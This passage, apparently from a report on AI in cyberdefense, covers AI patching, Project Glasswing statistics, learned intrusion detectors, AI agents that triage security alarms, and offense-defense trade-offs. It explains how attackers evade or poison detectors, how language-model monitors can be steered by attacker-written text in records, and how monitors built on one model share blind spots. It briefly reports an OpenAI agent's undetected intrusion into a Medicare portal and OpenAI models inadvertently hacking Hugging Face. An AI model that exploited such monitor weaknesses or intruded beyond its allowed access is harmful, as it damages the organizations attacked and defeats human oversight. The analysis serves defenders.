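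Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, had to meet that standard. When Popa and Flynn (2025) announced it in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, The Hacker News (2025) reported. It can also rewrite code to remove a whole class of flaws. SecurityBrief UK describes a later version that shows people a patch only after automatic checks that it fixes the cause, works as intended and follows the project's style.

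Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security flaws in two consecutive releases in 2026, more than in the previous 23 combined, and SecurityWeek put the year's total at over 1,800 by the end of July. For most flaws, one AI agent drafts several possible fixes, another picks the best, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. Big Sleep and CodeMender also examine new code every 24 hours, and in May they stopped more than 20 flaws before they reached users. These numbers are impressive, but they come from a company with a large security staff. Google did not publish the share of AI-written fixes that turned out to be wrong, which would be more useful for deciding how much review to skip.

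### Getting users to install it

When developers publish a patch for open-source software, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Engineers call the time between a patch's publication and its installation the patch gap.

Chrome's team can triage a flaw and release a tested fix in one or two days, but the fix doesn't take effect until people restart their browsers. Google is testing a schedule of two security releases a week and developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Most of this is ordinary engineering to avoid interrupting people, and has little to do with AI.

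The volunteer who maintains the image library has a harder problem, because many other programs may contain a copy of the library and each needs its own update. Chrome alone relies on more than 2,300 outside components, and Google has begun moving all of them to automatic updates. At smaller organizations, an administrator usually has to notice the new version, check that it doesn't break anything and install it. When updates aren't installed, it is hard for outsiders to tell, since the public record lists the flaw as patched while thousands of servers still run the old code.

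### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Anthropic's update of May 22 covers two searches that news reports often treated as one. About 50 partner organizations had examined their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Separately, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figure of 97 patches covers only the open-source search, but The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared it with the partners' 10,000 flaws.

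The figures for that search range from raw candidates to patches. The May totals for all severities come from The Next Web and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard sent to a security mailing list. The latest totals come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2.

| Stage | High or critical, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, Nov. 2 |
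|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by reviewers | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | – | – |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

By May, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws they knew about, and by November 12%. For serious flaws, the share in May was 14%. Dividing the bottom row by the top gives only 0.4% for May, because the top row counts all 23,019 candidates, most of which were still waiting for a first look and had not been reported to maintainers. The security company VulnCheck did the same calculation about five months into the project and got 0.8%, while noting that fewer than one in ten findings had reached a maintainer.

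Some reports also skip the outside check. Of the 1,596 flaws reported by May, 1,129 had gone straight to maintainers who wanted them unchecked. By November, 3,225 reports had gone out this way, not all of them at a maintainer's request. Outside firms had by then confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings those firms reviewed. Part of that gap is a backlog, and part comes from the definition of "real", which, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. In November Anthropic found so many duplicates among its reports that three of its totals fell.

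Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people repairing the flaws were overloaded. Those reports have since passed 90 days, so the first reason no longer applies to them. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still lack a known patch. Duplicates and unannounced fixes may account for some of them, but overload now looks like the main explanation.

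The cryptographer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, questioned the May figures. He thought it weird that so few of the flaws had patches, suspected that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. There is a good reason to withhold them, since attackers could exploit a published flaw that has no patch, but it means that outsiders couldn't check most of the claims.

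Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full report, and releases the report later. Anyone can then recompute the code to check that the report hasn't changed, but this doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious. Stronger evidence comes from maintainers and public catalogs, which had issued 733 identifiers for the project's findings by November. One is for a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website.

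Schneier also flatly denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Three days later, Epoch AI reached a more qualified view in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working way to use a flaw. Across all the tests, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

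Epoch AI had no good test of how well Mythos Preview finds flaws, so it relied on indirect evidence. Among 21 large organizations, the number of published high and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect much higher spending on the search for flaws. The model also found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it outdid earlier AI tools.

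Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better ranking. A model that can build an exploit can also prove that a flaw is real, which helps reduce false alarms. On this reading, Schneier was partly right about finding flaws, but a model that saves reviewers time could still matter a lot when reviewers are scarce.

### Why repair has become the bottleneck

An AI developer can search 1,000 projects at once by paying for more computing, but it can't add maintainers who know those projects. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send flaw reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, not counting those still unpatched.

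Repair goes much faster where the people who search the code also own it. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview and fixed all of them. Companies using Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, although it ran on a weaker model. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported. These groups differ in many ways, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to open source's reliance on volunteers and on private reports from outsiders. The main shortage, then, is of paid people with the knowledge and authority to change the code.

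As one remedy, Google and others have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, which supports open-source maintainers, and Anthropic has partnered with it. Google also helped found Akrites, a clearinghouse meant to spare maintainers from handling many separate reports. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. The credits are the least certain of these measures to help, because an organization that spends them on more scanning will lengthen the queue of reports.

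The AI companies have also begun to put more of their own effort into repair. When Anthropic added about 150 organizations to its project in June, it promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Many partners were already using the model to write patches. A report with a tested patch saves the volunteer some work, but the volunteer still has to decide whether to trust the patch. If a fifth of such patches were subtly wrong, as with the better systems in DARPA's final, careful review could take nearly as long as writing the patch.

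Preventing flaws keeps them out of the queue. The flaw in the image library is possible because C and similar languages let a program write outside the memory reserved for it. Rust, a newer language, blocks most mistakes of this kind. Google is using it to rewrite the parts of Chrome where such flaws are most common, including the code that reads images and fonts, and expects AI to speed up rewrites that would once have taken years. Most of Chrome is still written in C++, which shares C's weakness, so this will not help much with the flaws that people are reporting today. For those, Anthropic deliberately gave network administrators conventional advice: install patches sooner, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed records of network activity to help reveal attackers who get in through an unpatched flaw.

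## Detecting intrusions and malicious software

A large company's computers produce far more network records than people can read, so attacks that appear in the records can go unnoticed. Older security tools search for signatures, which are fragments of code or traffic copied from known attacks, but attackers can often evade these tools by rewriting their code. A learned detector uses machine learning to find more general patterns, so it has some chance of catching an attack that nobody has seen before.

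### Building and running a detector

Suppose the company with the hackable server hasn't installed the patch for its image library, and an attacker breaks in. Whoever builds the detector must first choose which records it monitors. Login records may reveal a stolen password, and records of outgoing traffic may reveal someone copying the company's model. A list of the programs that start on the server might show the image library opening a command line, which it normally has no reason to do. No detector can catch an attack that leaves no trace in the records it monitors.

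A detector can learn to tell attacks from harmless activity if it is trained on enough labeled examples of both. This approach suits malicious software, or malware, because security companies have collected huge numbers of samples. Intrusions into a particular network are rarer and more varied, so builders often train the detector on normal activity alone and have it flag whatever looks different. Such a detector may catch a new kind of attack, but it may also flag an administrator who makes a backup at an odd hour.

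The detector gives each event a score, and the company sets the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. An analyst then investigates and, if the attack is real, blocks the connection, disables the account or disconnects the server. Software can take these steps faster than a person, but then every false alarm cuts off a legitimate user.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested judging attack warnings by their lead time, precision, recall and the quality of their explanations. Lead time is the time between the warning and the next phase of the attack. Ten minutes is enough if software can cut the connection, but not if the only analyst is asleep. Precision is the share of warnings that concern real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that set off a warning. A good explanation tells the analyst what to check, for instance that an image library has started a program that is sending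 data to an unknown address. The measures can conflict, since a detector that waits for more evidence will be more precise but leave less time to act.

Lead time can also be negative. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, quotes Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, who said that months passed before anyone detected and disclosed an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. (Baker's employer sells monitoring tools.)

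### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Take a network with 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them malicious, and a detector with 99% recall that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events:

Real alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Precision ≈ 10 / 1,010 ≈ 1%

This detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 analysts working eight-hour days to find the ten real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

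If the company raised the threshold so that recall fell to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, analysts would see 8 real alarms and 100 false ones. Their work would be much easier, but they would miss two real events. Those misses may matter less than they seem to, because one intrusion usually leaves several suspicious events and analysts need to catch only one of them early enough.

Many false alarms occur because a detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern that turns out to be legitimate in that particular organization, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues explain in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). (A SOC, or security operations center, is the team that handles the alarms.) Only someone who checks the local context can tell that the activity is legitimate. Analysts with too many alarms can often investigate only a few of them, according to *Towards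 Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), and the rest may include a real attack.

### How attackers adapt

These calculations treat recall as fixed, but attackers can lower it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates how with a model that learns to tell wolves from huskies. If most of the wolf pictures contain snow, the model may learn to look for snow. That works on similar pictures, but anyone can fool the model by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Researchers found a similar weakness in an antivirus program already in use. The program had learned that certain strings of characters usually appear in harmless files, so the researchers got malware past it by attaching those strings.

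A developer can train the detector to ignore such clues, but it then tends to do worse on undisguised attacks because the clues were useful. Hoffman called this the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose, with invented figures, that one detector catches 99% of ordinary malware and no disguised malware, while another, trained to ignore the clues, catches 95% of ordinary malware and 80% of disguised malware. The first catches more overall as long as less than about 5% of malware is disguised. But attackers control that share, and they have a strong incentive to raise it once many companies use the first detector.

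Attackers can also probe a detector until something gets through, and a trick that fools one model will often fool others trained for the same task. If the detector keeps learning while in use, attackers can poison its data, for example by making their presence in the network look normal before they do anything harmful. But the detector has to keep learning, because its description of normal activity soon goes out of date.

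Hoffman thought defenders could still manage. Malware must still work after its author disguises it, and a defender can run a suspicious file on an isolated machine to see what it does. Microsoft's antivirus service included three models that counted only signs of malice, so adding harmless-looking material to a file could not lower its score. They were less accurate overall, but Microsoft used them alongside other defenses that could catch what they missed.

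Hoffman also judged automated flaw testing readier for large-scale use than real-time detection, and this has proved correct. Other parts of the study are out of date. In 2021 Hoffman expected the most sophisticated attackers to use machine learning against detectors. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the risk for every organization. Hoffman also noted that developers couldn't ask a model why it had made a decision. Language models do give reasons, although a fluent reason may be wrong. They also process text that attackers can write, such as a username in a login record, and may treat it as an instruction. The trade-off remains a problem wherever a detector relies on clues that an attacker can imitate.

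### AI agents that investigate alarms

The most important change is that language-model agents can now do some of the analyst's work. An agent searches the records surrounding an alarm, then dismisses the alarm or passes it to a person. This could ease the base-rate problem, because the agent uses evidence that the detector did not have.

Some of the early evidence is very thin. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an agent beat a set of fixed rules on six invented alarms by catching one more attack. *CORTEX* (Wei, 2025), written with staff of the vendor Fluency Security, reported that several cooperating agents raised substantially fewer false alarms than a single agent. It also released a dataset of real investigations. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested eleven models on analyzing incidents and sorting alarms. In the sorting test, each alarm came with a selected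 recording of network traffic, so the models did not have to work out which of a company's records to search.

Tsegai and colleagues tested how well AI agents recognize alarms caused by an attack. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through standard monitoring software, and gave the agents 1,247 of the resulting alarms one at a time. Of these, 225 came from the attack. The agents all ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and could search the same records. The team compared five common agent designs, and every one dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alarms. The simplest design, which made at most three searches before deciding, did best. The design that wrote itself checking questions used more than six times as much text and missed 70.2% of the attack alarms.

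The transcripts help explain this. Agents often took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they might have searched for the wrong thing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alarms when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alarm, although nobody may look at a dismissed alarm again.

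The team then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates and commits to an answer, another challenges the answer without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. When a search finds nothing, AIDA treats the result as a gap in the evidence and requires more evidence before dismissing an alarm. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alarms (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alarm took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents.

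The debate between agents probably contributes less than this description suggests. In a smaller test with 54 attack alarms, the investigating agent alone and the full system each caught 50. Adding the other two agents reduced the false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text. Most of the gain in attacks caught therefore seems to come from better instructions for the investigation.

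If AIDA's error rates carried over to the network with a million events, it would cut the 1,010 daily alarms to about 21, nearly half of them real, at a cost of roughly $110 a day. The best of the five common designs would leave about seven alarms but discard four of the ten real ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rates would hold elsewhere. The team had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alarms from the same recording. Of the 225 attack alarms, 220 came from the early stage in which an attacker scans a website for weaknesses, and AIDA missed four of the other five. On a second recording with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alarms with two false positives, but 20 is a small sample. The attackers in a recording also can't react to the agent. But GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, which might do better even in the simple designs.

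Tests inside working organizations would give stronger evidence, but few have published results. *I2C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on alarms about floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service, reports that most of these systems rely on prompting, fixed workflows and benchmark tests. The British government ran its pilots in real departments, and its AI minister told Parliament that they had helped organizations detect advanced cyber threats as well as find software flaws (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). Neither the minister nor the Cabinet Office said how many intrusions were caught, missed or falsely reported, so the pilots are evidence only for finding flaws.

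### When detection comes too late

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that better detection cannot reduce the risk of the worst failures at all. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. They consider a financial system in which many firms run AI agents built on the same model, so one fault or successful attack can affect them all at once.

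They treat expected harm as the product of three things: the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far the damage spreads. They then assume that no review can intercept an irreversible action, so only prevention, not monitoring, can lower the risk of such actions, for example by removing an agent's ability to perform them. Their model of systems running over time gives the same result. In a simplified version, irreversible failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ a year, and the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). If λ is 0.02, the chance over ten years is 18%, however good the monitors are. Prevention that halves λ lowers that chance to below 10%.

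Much of this conclusion is built into the assumption, which in cyberdefense is true of some steps in an attack but rarely of the whole attack. Once thieves have copied a model's parameters, nobody can take the copy back. But before that they usually have to break in, find the files and gain permission to read them, and an alarm at any of these steps can stop the theft. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, such an alarm would lower λ. Defenders can also gain time by holding any large transfer until someone approves it. Victims with good backups can reverse many other kinds of damage.

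The assumption becomes more realistic as attackers speed up. If an AI agent can break in and steal files within a few minutes, an analyst has little chance to stop it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre recommended two preventive measures in December, exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider how attackers respond to better detection. If an attacker has a fixed amount of effort, better detection of reversible attacks shifts that effort toward irreversible ones. Real attackers may instead give up when attacks become harder, which would make detection more useful than it is in the model. Nagaraj and Lee argue that in a long arms race, removing a dangerous ability is permanent, while a detector has to improve whenever attackers do. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative,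 so a company can't use it to decide how to divide its budget.

Their claim about shared blind spots is easier to check. If five monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, all five will miss only one attack in 100,000. If they run on the same model and miss the same attacks, they will still miss 10% together, however many monitors are added. The results from Tsegai and colleagues fall in between. Their five designs used one model, and all five missed the same 26 of 225 attack alarms, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent. Some of those attacks may have been hard to see. But AIDA caught 23 of the 26 using the same model, so most of these blind spots came from how the agents investigated. And as Hoffman pointed out, separately trained models can learn the same misleading clues.

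According to SecurityWeek, Britain's proposed Cyber Shield would coordinate detection and response across government and other organizations. An alarm at the first victim could then give the others time to prepare that they would otherwise lack. But if they all relied on the same detector, an attack that got past it at one organization could get past it at the others too. Adding a second detector from a different supplier is weak protection by itself, so a buyer should test it on the attacks that the first one missed.

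## Checking whether defensive research helps attackers or speeds up AI development

Offensive spillover occurs when research meant for defenders also helps attackers. For example, agents that find software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. Defensive research can also do harm more slowly, by giving companies and governments another reason to build stronger AI sooner. Researchers can make a rough check for both problems before they start a project.

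### The clearly-defensive rule

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues advised sticking to clearly defensive techniques. Defenders try to make attacks require a lot of effort and resources, and the group feared this would stop working if AI gave attackers many options that take almost no effort. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika added that the techniques should be hard for attackers to repurpose, so they preferred threat detectors to automated penetration testers. Woodside and Hendrycks also recorded a warning to funders that this research would do good only if funders strongly discouraged "gain-of-function attack capabilities". The phrase comes from biology, where some researchers give a virus new abilities to study it.

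Finding flaws is now the main defensive use of AI, and it breaks the rule because attackers can run the same tools. A tool that proves a flaw is real by triggering it has also done part of the work of building an exploit. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* notes that Claude Mythos Preview could both find and exploit flaws on its own. The 2021 paper was already inconsistent about this, because it listed training models to find software flaws as a promising project.

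Following the rule strictly would mean giving up flaw finding altogether. That would do more harm than good, since attackers would keep searching and maintainers can't patch flaws they don't know about. Detectors are also riskier than the rule implies, because attackers who get a copy of one can probe it in private.

### Four steps for checking a project

It is more useful to ask who will have the result, and when, than whether the technique counts as defensive. A research team can do this in four steps:

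1. List who else could use the result. The trained model, the published method and the flaws themselves may each help different people.
2. Estimate when those people will have it, both with the project and without it.
3. Estimate how fast defenders can act first. For a software flaw, this means installing the patch as well as writing it.
4. Work out how much time limits on access would buy, and which defenders would have to go without.

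Suppose a university team trains a model to find flaws in image libraries and plans to publish its parameters. Anyone could use the model from the day of release, including criminals who could never have trained it themselves. The plan fails the check because the volunteers who maintain the libraries would need weeks to work through the findings, and companies would then still have to install the patches. If the team kept the model private, ran it for maintainers and published it a year later, attackers would have to build their own in the meantime, and the plan might pass. A team that only writes patches creates less risk, although attackers can still use a published patch to locate the flaw.

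### How much a head start is worth

Suppose defenders get a new flaw finder today and use it to list the flaws in their software. The number of unpatched flaws on the list then halves every *h* months, and attackers get an equally good tool after *L* months. The share of flaws still open on that day is:

Share remaining = 2^(−*L*/*h*)

With a head start of five months, about 18% remain if *h* is 2 and 71% if *h* is 10.

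| Time to halve the unpatched flaws | *L* = 4 months | *L* = 5 months | *L* = 7 months | *L* = 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| 5 months | 57% | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 10 months | 76% | 71% | 62% | 50% |

Only the ratio of *L* to *h* matters, so repairing flaws twice as fast does as much good as delaying attackers twice as long. To get below 10%, defenders need a head start of more than three half-lives.

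Real repairs are less regular than the formula assumes. Maintainers often fix the worst flaws first, so the remaining ones are less dangerous on average. But the formula still gives a rough estimate of how long flaws last. In Project Glasswing, at least about 60% of the flaws that open-source maintainers knew about in May still had no known patch in November. That implies a half-life of at least seven months, unless many of those flaws were duplicates or had been fixed without an announcement.

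### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so attackers don't need permission to use it. The time these models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a reasonable estimate of *L*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

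The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and none of the simulated networks had defenders.

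Open-weight models were also cheaper, with one long run costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. Once users have their own copies of an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model, so the decision to publish a dangerous one is permanent.

With a half-life of seven months, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves between half and two-thirds of the known flaws open when attackers catch up. The lag may change, though. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. An open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November if the lag stayed the same, but AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. Some attackers also don't wait for open-weight models. A government may have its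 own model or steal one, in which case *L* could be close to zero.

According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Defenders who use the newest models can therefore keep finding flaws that attackers miss, but this doesn't help a company whose server still has a flaw that last year's model can find.

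### Why more searching may favor attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that if attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the extra effort would help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model counts zero days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them, and the defender's is enough to find *D*. If neither number exceeds *N* and the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero days is:

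Zero days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

In a program with 100 flaws, if the attacker and defender each find 10, about one will be on both lists and the attacker will have nine zero days. If each finds 50, the attacker will have 25. If each finds 90, the attacker will again have only nine, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which does little good when half built because invaders go around it, as Germany did when it avoided France's Maginot Line in the Second World War.

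The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which assumes that repair is quick. The slow repairs described earlier make that assumption doubtful. It is easy to change the formula so that the defender repairs only a share *p* of its findings before the attacker strikes:

Usable flaws = *A* × (1 − *p* × *D* / *N*)

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if the defender repairs all its findings | Usable if it repairs 80% | Usable if it repairs 40% |
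|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If the defender repairs only 40% of its findings in time, attackers gain from every increase in searching that both sides make. The same is true for any share below half. Defenders therefore eventually benefit only if their repair half-life, the time they take to fix half of their findings, is shorter than the attackers' lag. Chrome's developers probably meet this condition, since they can release a tested fix within days. Many volunteer projects probably don't, because their half-life is seven months or more and the attackers' lag is 4 to 7 months.

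This is an argument against giving everyone a better search tool at once, not against defenders searching. In both formulas, a defender who finds and repairs more flaws is always better off if the attacker's effort stays the same.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, which favor attackers. It also leaves out the possibility that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws as each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this overlap would favor defenders, who would already have found more of the flaws that attackers discover. They called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, but were more confident that it would favor defenders in the long run, provided that defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

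### What restricted release buys

A developer can lengthen the head start by letting defenders use a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI took a narrower approach with its Astra model, which it said had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

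Such limits delay attackers only until a comparable model without them appears, which takes about 4 to 7 months on AISI's figures. The delay is shorter if someone steals the model or a trusted tester misuses it. The limits also keep the model from honest people outside the program, such as the volunteer with the image library, who may need it more than a large bank does. A developer can partly make up for this by running the model for them and sending them tested patches.

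Restrictions on customers don't prevent the developer's own mistakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

### Three cases from 2026

The HAWK signature scheme was the easiest case. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message, and HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. In July, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model needed about 60 hours. NIST, the US standards agency, was still evaluating HAWK, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stressed that the finding affected no system in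 use. Attackers therefore had no deployed system to target, and NIST learned of the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme.

Publication also let outsiders check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack like this is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme. He also said, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking such schemes, since the world is still choosing new ones. There was still some spillover, because every other laboratory learned from the announcement that a model could do this kind of work.

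The critical PHP flaw that two firms found independently, which became public in October, was a harder case because websites were already running the affected software. In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe cited the security researcher Eric Rescorla's claim that attackers would rarely rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, along with a later study that supported it. If that were generally true, finding and fixing flaws would do little to reduce the supply available to attackers. One case can't refute the claim, but such overlap is to be expected when people search the same code with similar tools. The overlap made secrecy riskier and repair more valuable. The two-month repair effort fit well within a lag of 4 to 7 months, but an attacker who already had an equally good tool would not have had to wait that long.

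In the third and most serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They restricted access to the findings and did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. On December 2, US agencies had confirmed that the discoveries affect systems in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

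Nobody can patch a weakness in the underlying mathematics, so organizations have to replace the algorithms with newer ones that rest on different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, but most organizations have less money and expertise. If the number of vulnerable systems halved only every two years, a lag of 4 to 7 months would leave more than 80% of them exposed. Secrecy therefore matters much more here than it did for HAWK.

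Secrecy is also hard to maintain. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Its example is a different set of findings on lattice cryptography, which Anthropic shared privately in November. Rumors that AI had broken encryption spread before most people had any reliable information. Even a warning about the December findings could give something away. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed, told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of cryptography, could be at risk. That is sensible advice for defenders, but it also suggests to attackers where to look.

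### How defensive work can speed up the race

Demand for defensive tools could speed up the development of much more powerful AI in three ways, even if no attacker ever obtained the tools.

AI developers can argue that the world needs stronger models for defense. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The signers said AI could fix weaknesses that had built up for years if people used the "defenders' window" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Some of the signers were also building the models that would close that window. Each stronger model makes attacks more dangerous, which developers can then give as a reason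 to build another one for defense.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika answered a similar argument that well-meaning developers must race ahead of everyone else. They thought it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and doubted that a lead would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety research. Their answer applies well to finding flaws, because a better search tool doesn't add maintainers to fix them. It applies less well if the stronger model also writes patches that people can trust without much review.

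Security products also earn money that companies can spend on training. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell tools for scanning and repairing code. In September, both were preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Axios, trying to convince investors that they were growing fast. But customers buy the same models for programming and office work, so the companies would probably have built them without a security market. Security revenue therefore probably speeds up AI development only slightly, except where a company trains a model mainly to sell it for security.

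Competition between governments may matter more. In June 2026, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged leaders to use AI "deliberately to strengthen defense", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A rival government can't easily tell whether a national flaw-finding program is for defense or attack, because both use the same tools. The rival may build a larger program to be safe, and the first government may then expand its own.

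Better defense could still make states safer in the end. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because modest forces can keep the peace, and worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because peace requires heavy arming and any war is large. A very large attacking advantage makes war likely but also shorter and less damaging. If cyber conflict worked the same way and attackers now had a very large advantage, a small improvement in defense could make matters worse before a larger one made them better. But states routinely attack each other's networks without going to war, so the model is a weak guide to what they will do.

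### Would attackers get these abilities anyway?

AI developers often argue that attackers will get the same abilities whatever defenders do. Anthropic and OpenAI used this argument to defend their work on cryptography, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written the day before that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) adds in its subtitle that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it.

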